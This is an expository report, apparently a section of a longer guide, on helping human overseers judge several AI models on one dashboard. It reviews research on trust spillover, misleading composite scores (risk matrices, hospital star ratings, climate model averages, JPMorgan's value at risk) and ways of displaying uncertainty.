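Most of this research used students or online volunteers, so the US Air Force tested whether its pilots make the same errors. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment. Joseph Lyons and colleagues put thirteen experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator, where each flew six scenarios with four drones. In each scenario, the pilot monitored the drones for errors and then chose one to strike a ground target. One drone was unreliable in four of the scenarios. Its errors did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three drones, but they did increase the mental workload the pilots reported.

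One possible reason is expertise, since pilots have spent years working with equipment that fails one part at a time and know what a drone in formation should look like. Another is the realism of the task. A pilot who has to send one drone to a target has a practical reason to compare them, while a student watching gauges in a laboratory has less at stake.

The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. A comparison within 13 people has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust only if the average drop is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a large effect. Each pilot saw several scenarios, which makes each pilot's average less noisy but doesn't make the sample larger. Lyons told Dolan that the study was small and needed replication.

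The procedure may have helped the pilots distinguish between the drones. *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides by Mator and Piper made during data collection, describes the error as a drone that lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report it, after which a controller told them about it over the headset. After each scenario, they had to say which drone had made an error before rating their trust. The experiment thus alerted pilots to each mistake within seconds and had them connect it to a particular drone. Few dashboards do either, so an organisation shouldn't expect its own experts to match the pilots without similar help.

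Naming the drones differently had no detectable effect. In some scenarios all four had the same platform name, and in others two were called "SNAKE" and two "LION", with suggested differences in capability. Lyons thought the scenarios might not have given pilots enough reason to use the distinction. Still, the result suggests that putting a vendor's name beside each model won't by itself lead overseers to track each model's reliability separately.

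Lyons also contributed to a study with the opposite result. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) showed online participants swarms of robots in which some members had degraded. Participants were less willing to rely on a swarm with more degraded members, even after the researchers adjusted for how many targets the swarm found. But they judged the swarm as a whole, so they had no chance to trust some robots more than others. An overseer who sees only a fleet-level health score is in a similar position.

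### Performance information and training

*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) used a task closer to supervising several AI models. Participants controlled four simulated drones, each with software that identified targets as enemy or friendly. Participants could check an identification by inspecting the image. The study compared a fleet with one inaccurate drone to a fleet without one.

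When one drone was inaccurate and participants received performance information, they verified more identifications, spent longer on each image and made more mistakes overall. They also rated the other drones as less trustworthy, although those drones were always right. Extra checks would have been sensible for the inaccurate drone, but checking the others could not reveal any errors and took time that participants could have spent checking the inaccurate one.

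Walliser and colleagues recommend well-designed cues and training to counter system-wide trust, though they did not measure the effect of either. Their findings indicate that performance information alone may not be enough, so an organisation that shows each model's precision may also have to teach overseers how to apply it.

Such training could use an organisation's own past alerts. Staff would look at a mistake, name the model that made it, and say which other models, if any, they should now trust less. For example, a mistake by one antivirus product is some reason to doubt another that uses the same engine, but a mistake by a sepsis model is no reason to doubt an unrelated fracture detector.

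Performance figures can also raise trust without making it more selective. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested a single target-recognition aid and told some participants its false-alarm rate. Those participants trusted the aid more, but trust did not differ between the high and low false-alarm versions. Both versions had the same overall reliability, so equal trust was partly justified. But the higher trust among participants who saw a figure suggests that disclosing one can reassure people, so higher trust doesn't prove that overseers have understood the numbers.

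### Spillover between algorithms and between tasks

Distrust can also spread between algorithms that do different jobs. In *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), people did a series of tasks with help from different algorithms. Poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones, according to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). The proposed explanation is that a failure weakens people's belief that they and algorithms can work well together at all. Biswas and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who had watched one AI system do harm extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more than they did with human agents.

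Biswas and colleagues studied one AI across several tasks. This is relevant to dashboards because a language model may have a separate track record for each type of work. Their 240 participants worked with the same simulated assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, completing ten trials of each task. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and the order of the tasks varied. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then learned the correct answer. They also estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

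People carried these estimates into the next task. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher, or about 4 by a simpler statistical method. A person who finished the picture task at 85% would start the grammar task about 15 points higher than someone who had finished the travel task at 35%. This is the second error from the table, in which people trust the AI on a task where it is usually wrong because it did well on another.

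Part of this carry-over may come from stable differences between people, because some participants trusted automation more throughout. However, the accuracy people saw in the previous task also predicted their next starting estimate when the researchers left the earlier estimate out of the statistical model. Since task order was random, this is better evidence that experience itself carried over. The researchers treat a complete reset as the rational response, which seems too strict because both tasks used the same assistant. A person who knows nothing about its travel planning could reasonably take some guidance from how well it handled grammar.

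Within each task, participants also updated their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would require. For example, an overseer might expect a model to be right 80% of the time, as confidently as if that estimate came from ten past cases. If only 10 of the next 20 outputs are right, the estimate under Bayes' rule should fall to (8 + 10) / 30, or 60%, but someone who updates half as far would still expect about 70%. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they let it answer, so slow updating would keep an overseer delegating to a weak model for longer.

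### Why overseers need to see outcomes

The participants in that study learned the correct answer after every trial, which overseers rarely do. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens without that feedback. Students first answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. The first four discussions gave the assistant a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

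| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Assistant had been right every time | Assistant had been wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% switched | 61% switched |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student felt unsure about. In the third, it was one the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer. The third experiment also randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, which makes it the best test. An assistant's track record mattered a great deal when students learned the correct answers. When they didn't, track record made no significant difference, and the assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded almost half of the students to switch.

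Many dashboards show only a verdict. Jones and colleagues also tested a one-line message that gave an answer without reasons. Far fewer students switched, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed the message when its source had always been right, and 6% did when its source had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Removing a model's persuasive explanations may therefore reduce overtrust, but it doesn't help people learn which model to trust.

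Trust in the assistants usually started high and fell only when students saw evidence of errors. In a fourth experiment, students trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% versus 65%). Overseers may therefore trust a new model on a dashboard more than its record supports, and continue to do so if nobody reports the outcomes.

What people say about a model can differ from how they use it. In the second experiment, students who received no feedback rated the assistant that had always been right as less error-prone than the one that had always been wrong, but they followed both equally often. Staff who correctly name the weakest model in a survey may therefore still check it no more than the others.

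Each student in the first three experiments met only one adviser, so the results concern how people learn about one source, not how they tell several apart on the same screen. The assistants were also arguing for assigned answers, sometimes false ones, which ordinary monitoring models aren't instructed to do. And people can sometimes learn to distinguish good human advisers from bad ones without feedback, as they did in two earlier studies that Jones and colleagues discuss. In one, people estimated the dates of historical events, and a wildly wrong date could reveal a poor adviser. In the other, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works as long as the people themselves are usually right.

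Both routes depend on the overseer already knowing something about the answer. This may also help explain why the fighter pilots succeeded, since they could see for themselves that a drone was lagging. A radiologist who reads the scan has a similar advantage over an administrator who sees only that a login is "high risk". Even so, feedback alone doesn't guarantee that people will trust each model separately. People received feedback in the four-gauge experiment by Geels and colleagues and in the three-task study, and their trust still spread. Overseers are therefore most likely to blend their trust where outcomes arrive late, mistakes are hard to trace to a model and they can't judge the answer themselves. That prediction draws on experiments that differ in many other ways, so a team should test it on its own staff.

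An individual overseer also sees too few outcomes to notice modest differences between models. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and the overseer learns the results of 20 outputs from each. The weaker model will do at least as well as the stronger one in about a quarter of such samples. An overseer can notice a very noisy model from experience, but the team needs its pooled records to detect smaller gaps.

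Existing trust also affects which outcomes overseers see. If a model raises five alerts a week and an overseer who distrusts it opens only one in ten, the overseer will take 40 weeks to see 20 results. Someone who accepts every answer without checking may never find out which were wrong. To correct for both habits, a team can regularly send overseers the results of a random sample of each model's outputs, including alerts that nobody opened and answers that everybody accepted. The team should label each result with the model's name.

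## Deciding what may be reduced to one score

Even overseers who know each model's record depend on whoever decided what the score combines. Risk managers, health officials and climate scientists have made such decisions for much longer than the people who run AI dashboards, and some of their summaries have failed in well-documented ways. Combining sound inputs caused some of these failures. Others came from a figure that was already wrong before it was included in the summary, and these need a different remedy.

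### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with probability on one axis and severity on the other. A manager places each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour sets the risk's priority. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that matrices keep workshops on track and focus managers on the highest priorities. But *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that they can give a smaller risk a higher priority than a larger one.

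For example, suppose a manager rates risks on a four-cell grid, and the worst possible loss is $10 million. The manager calls a probability high if it is above 50% and a loss high if it is above $5 million. A risk is green if both ratings are low, yellow if one is high, and red if both are high.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $3.5 million | Green | $1.4 million |
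| B | 65% | $1 million | Yellow | $650,000 |
| C | 5% | $7 million | Yellow | $350,000 |

Risk A has more than twice the expected loss of B and four times that of C, yet it has the lowest priority. This can happen even if the manager estimated every number correctly, because the ranking uses only whether each number is above or below the midpoint. A risk just under both midpoints therefore ranks lower than one that is over one midpoint and close to zero on the other.

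For each of the three risks, the probability and the loss as a share of $10 million add up to 75%. Among all risks with that total, green ones have expected losses of $1.25 million to $1.41 million, and yellow ones have expected losses below $1.25 million. A manager who dealt with yellow risks first would get every comparison between yellow and green wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. Cox found that this can happen when probability and severity are negatively correlated, which is common because frequent problems are often mild and severe ones rare.

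The grid fails even though it meets a sensible design rule. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's conditions for colours to agree with a numerical ranking. One is that every red risk must be larger than every green one. This means red and green cells can't share a side. Expected loss rises along the side, so risks near its low end in the red cell would be smaller than risks near its high end in the green cell. The four-cell grid meets this condition because every red risk has an expected loss above $2.5 million and every green risk has one below that, but the condition doesn't cover comparisons that involve yellow.

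Whoever made the estimates could have noticed the reversal by multiplying probability by loss, but a board that received only the coloured grid didn't have those numbers. The obvious remedy is to rank risks by expected loss and keep the grid as an illustration. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which retells Cox's example about fuel leaks, goes further and describes a numerical tool that works from diagrams of the steps in an attack. Managers who have only rough guesses may still prefer a matrix, but they shouldn't give much weight to the difference between neighbouring colours. The same applies to a dashboard that grades AI models by classing their errors as frequent or rare and as serious or minor.

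### Hospital star ratings

Hospital ratings combine measurements that have no common unit, whereas the inputs to a matrix combine naturally into an expected loss. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US Medicare insurance programme, gives hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars. According to the AAMC, an association of US medical schools and teaching hospitals, the method used until 2020 covered 51 measures in seven groups (AAMC, 2021). Mortality, safety, readmissions and patient experience each had a weight of 22%, and the other three groups had 4% each.

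The weights in a hospital's star rating are a judgement about priorities, because no experiment could establish that its death rate matters exactly as much as its patients' opinion of their care. A hospital's stars therefore depend on that judgement as well as on its performance. A patient who cares mainly about surviving an operation might rank the same hospitals differently.

Within each group, CMS used a statistical model that inferred each measure's weight from how the measures varied together, so new data could shift the weights without anyone deciding to. In July 2018, some hospitals saw their stars change in a confidential preview. CMS did not publish those ratings, and it asked for comments on possible changes to the method in *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Period*.

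Technical choices had moved hospitals between grades before. In December 2017, CMS changed a step in its numerical calculations and stopped trimming extreme scores, among other revisions. About 10% of hospitals then earned five stars, compared with about 2% under the earlier method, according to Open Minds' *Under New CMS Hospital Care Rating Methodology, More Hospitals Earn Highest & Lowest Ratings*. Someone who saw a hospital rise from four stars to five couldn't tell from the stars whether its care had improved or the formula had changed.

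In 2021, CMS replaced the statistical model with simple averages and reduced the seven groups to five. Premier, a company that sells services to hospitals, gives the new weights in *How Updated Star Ratings Impact Your Hospital* as 22% for each of the four main groups and 12% for timely and effective care. If a hospital lacks data for a group, CMS divides that group's weight among the others in proportion to their weights.

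The American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022) illustrates this with a hospital that has no scores for safety or patient experience, the two measure groups in which hospitals most often lack scores.

| Group | Weight with all five groups | Weight without safety and patient experience |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 22% | 39.3% |
| Readmissions | 22% | 39.3% |
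| Timely and effective care | 12% | 21.4% |
| Safety | 22% | – |
| Patient experience | 22% | – |

Suppose a hospital scores 0.5 above average on mortality and readmissions, 0.5 below average on safety and patient experience, and exactly average on timely care. Its total is 0 with all five groups, but rises to +0.39 without safety and patient experience, because the rule removes its two weakest results. Collibra's AI trust score has the same flaw, since it rises when monitoring stops for an agent that was failing its checks.

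CMS tries to limit the problem by comparing each hospital only with others that have scores in the same number of measure groups. But those groups may differ between hospitals. The American Hospital Association reports that 74% of hospitals have scores in all five groups and the other 26% fall into 14 combinations. These are all the possible combinations of three or four groups that include mortality or safety, as CMS requires. One hospital might have scores for mortality, readmissions and timely care, and another for safety, patient experience and timely care. CMS would place them in the same peer group although they have only timely care in common.

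Ratings also remain volatile for hospitals that report fewer measures, especially small rural ones. The association represents hospitals and has an interest in criticising the ratings, but this finding is to be expected because each remaining measure carries more weight and a small hospital's results vary more by chance. A hospital's quality staff could trace a change in its rating to the missing groups of measures, but a patient comparing two four-star hospitals would have to look at the measures behind the ratings.

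CMS handles thin data well in one respect. Relias Media's *Latest CMS Star Ratings Include Welcome Changes* reports that CMS gave no rating to 1,181 hospitals in the 2021 release because they had too little data. A dashboard could likewise show "not enough cases" for a new model, which would be less misleading than a yellow light.

### Climate models that run hot

Climate scientists seem to have had an easier task, because their models all estimate the same quantities, such as climate sensitivity (the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles). For years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, relied mainly on the average and spread of all the models. Scientists call this practice "model democracy" because it gives every model equal weight.

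Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) explains why researchers kept averaging climate models even though they knew the models weren't independent. Nobody had found an alternative that worked better in general, and the average gave reasonable results because the models' range of climate sensitivities happened to agree with other evidence.

That agreement ended with the generation of models known as CMIP6. In 18% of them, doubling carbon dioxide produced more than 5°C of warming, whereas the IPCC judged 2.5°C to 4°C likely. The most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age also had trouble reproducing it. A city planner who received only the average could not see that some models were less credible, as specialists could by comparing the models with these records.

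A few such models can shift an average substantially. If eight models have a sensitivity of 3°C and two have 5.5°C, the average is 3.5°C, which matches none of them. The median would stay at 3°C. It offers some protection against a minority of bad models, but none when most models share the same fault.

For its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped treating climate models' temperature projections as equally plausible, which *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) describes as a new approach. The IPCC averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by their agreement with observed temperatures, then combined that average with a simpler climate model tuned to the narrower range of sensitivity. Depending on the emissions scenario, the new projections for 2100 were 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the models, or 15% to 29% less warming from the present.

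The IPCC published its corrected figures only for global temperature and sea level, so researchers studying local rainfall or heatwaves still had to work from the raw models, and many weighted them equally. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* describes a study of marine life in which the world warmed by 18°C by 2300 and ocean species died out en masse, an outcome scientists consider extremely unlikely. A dashboard team could make a similar mistake if it reweighted the headline score but kept basing its alerts on the old average.

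*Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature* led by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, urged other researchers to follow the IPCC. In an article for Carbon Brief, the same team wrote that an easy way to do this is to screen models by how much they warm in the shorter term as carbon dioxide rises. Keeping only models within the likely range of 1.4°C to 2.2°C closely reproduces the IPCC's global temperatures but discards 40% of the models, compared with 60% when screening by long-term sensitivity.

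Both screens throw away useful information, because a model that is too hot can still be good at something else. For example, projections of drought in the North American southwest have little to do with a model's sensitivity. The team's other suggestion avoids this loss by looking at what each model shows when the world has warmed by 2°C, whenever that happens in the model. Hot models reach 2°C sooner, so their main fault has much less effect on the result. But planners also need to know when the warming will arrive, and that requires a separate estimate.

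Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) disputed this advice in the same journal, in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. Such models are worth keeping available because a sensitivity above 5°C remains possible, at odds of roughly one in twenty. Hausfather's team also recommends them for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. For an AI dashboard, this suggests that a model with a poor record should have little influence on the best estimate, but that its warnings of a rare disaster should remain visible somewhere.

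### JPMorgan's value at risk

At JPMorgan Chase, the summary misled people mainly because of the model behind it. In 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Like other banks, JPMorgan limited its traders' risk using value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in twenty. VaR lets a manager monitor the risk of thousands of positions with one number.

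In January 2012 the office's trades pushed its VaR over the limit. At the end of the month the office adopted a new VaR model. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later found that the new model cut the office's reported VaR by half, from $132 million to $66 million. The traders had not reduced their positions, and they could now add to them because reported VaR was back under the limit.

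*Spreadsheet Snags* (Treasury & Risk, 2013) reports that the bank's own review attributed part of the drop in VaR to an error in a spreadsheet formula. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%. The error halved every change the formula calculated, which made the market look calmer than it was. The bank's reviewers could not determine exactly how much of the drop in VaR the error explained.

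Several people at the bank could have noticed. Its model reviewers approved the new formula, and senior managers knew that it would lower the figure. In February, a risk manager in the office dismissed another risk measure, which showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. Shareholders had much less information. In April the bank published an average VaR of $67 million for the office without mentioning the new model. In May it returned to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million.

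Calculating VaR with both models for a few weeks and plotting the results together would have made the problem much easier to notice. Breaking the bank's total down by office would not have solved it, because the office's own figure was wrong. The office also had an incentive to welcome a lower number because it was over its limit, and one of its own employees had developed the model.

JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) says the bank replaced the senior managers responsible and changed how it governed its models. A board committee also recommended more systematic reports to directors on model risk, model approval and breaches of important limits. In early 2013 the bank changed the formula for these derivatives again, adopting at least its fourth model since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*. This time the bank announced the switch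 and said the effect on average VaR in its investment bank was insignificant. To compare the new figure with the old one, a reader needs to know that the formula changed and how much the change affected the result.

### Which failures better aggregation would fix

A team can distinguish these causes by asking whether perfect inputs would have prevented the failure and whether showing the inputs separately would have exposed it.

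| Case | Would perfect inputs have prevented it? | Would separate inputs have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | No | Yes |
| Hospital stars | No, since weights and missing groups would still matter | Yes |
| Climate average | Yes | Yes, to a reader who also knew how each model had performed |
| JPMorgan's VaR | Yes | No |

A better display could prevent the errors of the matrix and the star ratings. The climate average needed a performance record for each model as well as separate results. JPMorgan needed someone outside the trading office to test the new model, with the authority to reject it. A company that buys an AI dashboard is in a similar position to JPMorgan if the vendor both updates a model and reports its accuracy. Listing every model on its own row won't help if the vendor has miscalculated the accuracy in each row.

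### Testing a ranking against other weights

A team can calculate how much a ranking by composite score depends on the weights. For example, it could rank three monitors using different weights for sensitivity and precision.

| Monitor | Sensitivity | Precision | Score with equal weights | Score with 60% on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 40% | 65 | 70 |
| Q | 75% | 60% | 67.5 | 69 |
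| R | 70% | 35% | 52.5 | 56 |

Q wins with equal weights, and P wins when sensitivity gets 60%. If one model leads by *a* points on the first measure and trails by *b* points on the second, the order flips when the first measure's weight reaches

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

P leads by 15 points on sensitivity and trails by 20 on precision, so it ranks first only when sensitivity gets more than 20/35, or 57%, of the weight. If the team's members would defend weights on both sides of 57%, the score can't show which monitor is better, and the dashboard shouldn't rank them. The team would do better to discuss how many more false alarms they would accept for one extra detection.

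R comes last whatever the weights, because both other monitors beat it on both measures. A single score can therefore rank some models firmly and others arbitrarily. If the score has more than two inputs, the team can recalculate the ranking with several hundred sets of weights that its members consider reasonable and count how often each model comes first. It should also leave out each input in turn, to test the effect of missing data, and vary each input within its margin of error.

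### A checklist for a proposed score

1. Do the inputs measure the same thing? Several detectors' probabilities that one file is fake do, although even then the average of calibrated forecasts needs recalibrating. Precision, server uptime and completeness of documentation do not. The team should either show such inputs separately or convert them into a common unit, such as the expected cost of errors.

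2. Are the models' records comparable? They should cover similar cases and periods, count results in the same way, and contain enough cases for the comparison. If an input is missing, the display should say so and should not quietly give its weight to the others.

3. Does the ranking survive other reasonable weights? If it doesn't, the dashboard can show the models as tied or show the measures side by side. If the score triggers an action automatically, the team should also check whether reasonable changes in the weights would move a model across the threshold.

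4. Does a change of model show as a change of model? The chart should have a visible break and a version label at the date of the change. Before the switch, the team should run the old and new versions on the same cases and report the difference, because afterwards the vendor may no longer offer the old version.

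## Drawing uncertainty so that people use it

A score can pass all these checks and still mislead people if its display misrepresents how uncertain it is. Most experiments on drawing uncertainty have used forecasts of storms, epidemics or bus times, and few have used AI alerts, so their results can guide dashboard designers but don't prove what will work on an AI dashboard.

### One band or many lines

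When several forecasts disagree, a designer can draw each one as a line or replace them all with a band. The US National Hurricane Center draws a band, called the cone of uncertainty, around a storm's expected path. Forecasters set its width from their past errors, so that the storm's centre should stay inside about two-thirds of the time. The cone widens because the storm's position is harder to predict further ahead, and its width does not depend on the storm's size.

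The cone on a storm forecast map shows uncertainty about the storm's path, but many people read its width as the storm's size. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) describes an earlier experiment by Ruginski and colleagues that compared five displays. People who saw a cone expected more damage at places the storm would reach later, while people who saw a set of possible tracks expected less damage there.

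Padilla and colleagues then asked 179 students to estimate a storm's size or wind speed when it reached an oil rig, using a nine-step scale. At the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone raised their estimates of size by 0.69 steps more than students who saw tracks. For wind speed, the difference was 0.85 steps. Afterwards, 70% of cone viewers said the display showed the storm growing, compared with 39% of track viewers. A widening band around a model's predicted error rate could likewise lead readers to mistake growing uncertainty for a growing problem.

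Drawing possible storm tracks as separate lines causes a different error. In a second experiment, 43 students saw two rigs and chose the one that would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when the nearer one lay on a track, but in 304 of 688 when the farther one lay on a track. Each track is only a sample of where the storm might go, yet students treated a rig under a track as especially exposed. A third experiment, which let students answer "equal damage", had a similar result. Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues found in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* that readers can also attach meaning to incidental features of a drawing, such as the points where lines cross.

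People may trust a band more than lines even when they make worse predictions from it. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 1,299 participants in total. In the first two, each person saw 16 charts of predicted COVID-19 deaths, rated how much they trusted each one, and said whether deaths would rise or fall over the next two weeks. Fifteen charts showed between one and fifteen forecasts as lines, and one showed a 95% interval as a band. Trust rose with the number of forecasts, then levelled off at six to nine. But people gave some of their highest ratings to the interval and the single forecast, and they were most likely to predict wrongly when they saw the interval.

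In the third experiment, different groups saw the same band with different labels. People still trusted it highly when it was labeled a 50% or even a 25% interval, although a 25% interval should miss three times out of four. High trust in a dashboard's summary band is therefore weak evidence that overseers understand it.

Showing a small selection of forecasts may work better than either extreme. *Striking a Balance* (2024) compared eight designs in two experiments, with 695 and 389 participants, using sets of 24 to 44 real forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. In the most successful design, software sorted the forecasts into eight clusters by their final values and plotted one from each. An outlier could form its own cluster and so stay on the chart. In the first experiment, participants' guesses about deaths four weeks later were 16% closer to the real figure with this design than with every forecast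 on the chart. In the second, they were 11% closer, a difference that was barely statistically significant. On a date when most forecasts were close to the outcome, every design worked well, so the choice of design seems to matter most when many forecasts are wrong.

Bands also hide how forecasts group together. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 440 people to match charts of climate forecasts to the pattern behind them. When the forecasts were evenly spread, people who saw all 22 lines were 64 percentage points more likely to choose the right pattern than people who saw a double band showing 50% and 95% intervals. Bands led people to assume that forecasts bunch in the middle. If four AI models score a case near 20% and four near 80%, a band would make 50% look most likely, although no model gave that answer. The answer options were also drawn as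 lines, which may have exaggerated the advantage of lines. A selection of nine lines conveyed some patterns less well than all 22.

The same researchers tested, with 796 people, whether a chart could give some forecasts more weight than others. They made a forecast's line thicker or more opaque if many other forecasts lay nearby. This rarely affected how well people recognised the pattern. But when the outermost lines were faint, people were less likely to accept the highest forecast as a realistic upper limit, by 23 percentage points in one comparison. Only 2% said they couldn't see the two faintest lines, so most people had noticed these forecasts and discounted them.

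Fading could therefore suit a model with a poor record, because its warning would stay visible but influence readers less. However, the weights in this experiment measured agreement with other forecasts, not accuracy. Fading may also mislead readers. One design in *Striking a Balance* used darker lines for paths that many forecasts shared, and some participants took the darkest lines as the limits of what could happen. Their predicted ranges contained the real outcome less often than those of people who saw every forecast in the same shade.

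A designer can also let people ask for more lines. In *Effects of Forecast Number, Order, and Cost in Multiple Forecast Visualizations* (2024), participants could choose how many wind forecasts to see before deciding, and they looked at more when the outcome was ambiguous. This supports a display that starts with a few forecasts and offers the rest on request, at least if the first few make the ambiguity obvious.

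### Outcomes that people can count

An interval gives two limits but doesn't show how likely the values between them are. A quantile dot plot shows a fixed number of equally likely outcomes instead. Suppose an app predicts when a bus will arrive and draws 20 dots along a timeline, each standing for a 5% chance. If three dots lie before 8:10, a passenger who reaches the stop at 8:10 can count them to find a 15% chance of having missed the bus.

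Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) introduced this design in *When (ish) is My Bus?*. People's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times less with dots than with a smooth curve, and people were more confident in their estimates. The gain is modest, and reading a probability correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested how well people make decisions with different displays of uncertainty in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. Participants chose when to leave for a bus and earned money according to the result. With a 50-dot quantile dotplot, their choices earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time, and were more consistent. A cumulative curve, which shows the probability that the bus will have arrived by each time, did almost as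 well. Both displays led to better decisions than written statements of probability, whose usefulness depended on which probability the designer chose to state.

On an AI dashboard, 20 dots could represent a model's past alerts, with filled dots for the correct ones. A model with a precision of 45% would have nine filled dots, and one with a precision of 5% would have one. Overseers could see the difference without interpreting a percentage. The bus experiments make this design reasonable to try, but their participants saw one forecast at a time and had a clear payoff, whereas an overseer may have ten models and no agreement on how much a missed case matters.

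### Colour that fades with uncertainty

Designers often use colour for a value and a second visual feature, such as paleness, for its uncertainty. This produces many similar shades that readers find hard to tell apart. *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes* (Correll, Moritz and Heer, 2018) instead proposes palettes that use many colours where uncertainty is low and merge them as it rises. For example, a palette might have eight colours for the most certain values, then four, then two, and a single grey for the least certain.

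In an online experiment, people who used these palettes gave more weight to uncertainty when making decisions than people who used ordinary two-feature maps. The palette keeps readers from acting on differences that the data can't support. Two models with precisions of 45% and 55%, each measured from 20 alerts, would appear in the same muted colour until the team labelled more alerts.

A palette that greys out poorly tested models is dangerous for urgent alerts. If a new model estimates a 90% risk of internal bleeding for one patient and a 10% risk for another, the palette would make the two patients look alike. Such a palette is safer for comparing models than for deciding which patient to see first.

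### Graded alarms

A graded alarm, often called a likelihood alarm, has several levels that show how likely a problem is. For example, a team could keep all 1,050 alerts from monitor B's lowest threshold and colour them by score, instead of choosing one of its three thresholds.

| Level | Real problems | False alarms | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 50 | 38% |
| Orange | 15 | 247 | 6% |
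| Yellow | 15 | 693 | 2% |

An overseer with time for 80 checks would find 30 problems by checking the red alerts, but only about five by picking from all 1,050 at random.

Experiments suggest that people can use these levels. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) gave people a tracking task and a set of numbers to monitor. Graded alarms, either coloured or spoken, helped them divide their attention between the two and didn't necessarily add to their mental load. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded alarms with on-off ones. Participants trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more often, and did better on both the alarm task and a second task. Being able to check alarms against the raw data helped participants detect problems with both kinds of alarm, but with on-off alarms the checking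 hurt their performance on the second task.

Each level has to mean the same thing for every model. If every vendor calls the top third of its own scores "red", one model's red alerts may be right 60% of the time and another's 10%. The team should set the levels from each model's measured precision on local cases. A noisy model might then have no red level.

### Uncertainty about a case and doubt about a model

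When a model gives a scan a 70% chance of showing a bleed, the 70% reflects uncertainty about the case. An overseer also has reason to doubt the model, because the scans it rates at 70% may not show bleeds 70% of the time. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) calls the first kind probabilistic uncertainty and the second incertitude, which is uncertainty about how well a model describes reality.

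Suppose two models each score a case at 70%. Among past cases with that score, 70 of 100 were positive for the first model and 7 of 10 for the second. By the Wilson method, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78% for the first model and from 40% to 89% for the second. A chart that shows only "70%" for both leaves out this difference. Most charts leave it out because a model produces a probability with every output, while measuring how reliable that probability is requires labelled cases and someone to keep records of them.

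Disagreement between models is not a reliable substitute for that record. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) tested eight image-recognition models on two sets of images that many people had labelled. People gave more than one valid answer for 50.4% of the images in one set and 33.5% in the other, while the models converged on a single answer. A model's own uncertainty correlated only weakly with human disagreement (0.24 to 0.55), and measures of disagreement between models did only modestly better. A narrow spread can therefore mean that a case is easy or that all the models are missing the same ambiguity.

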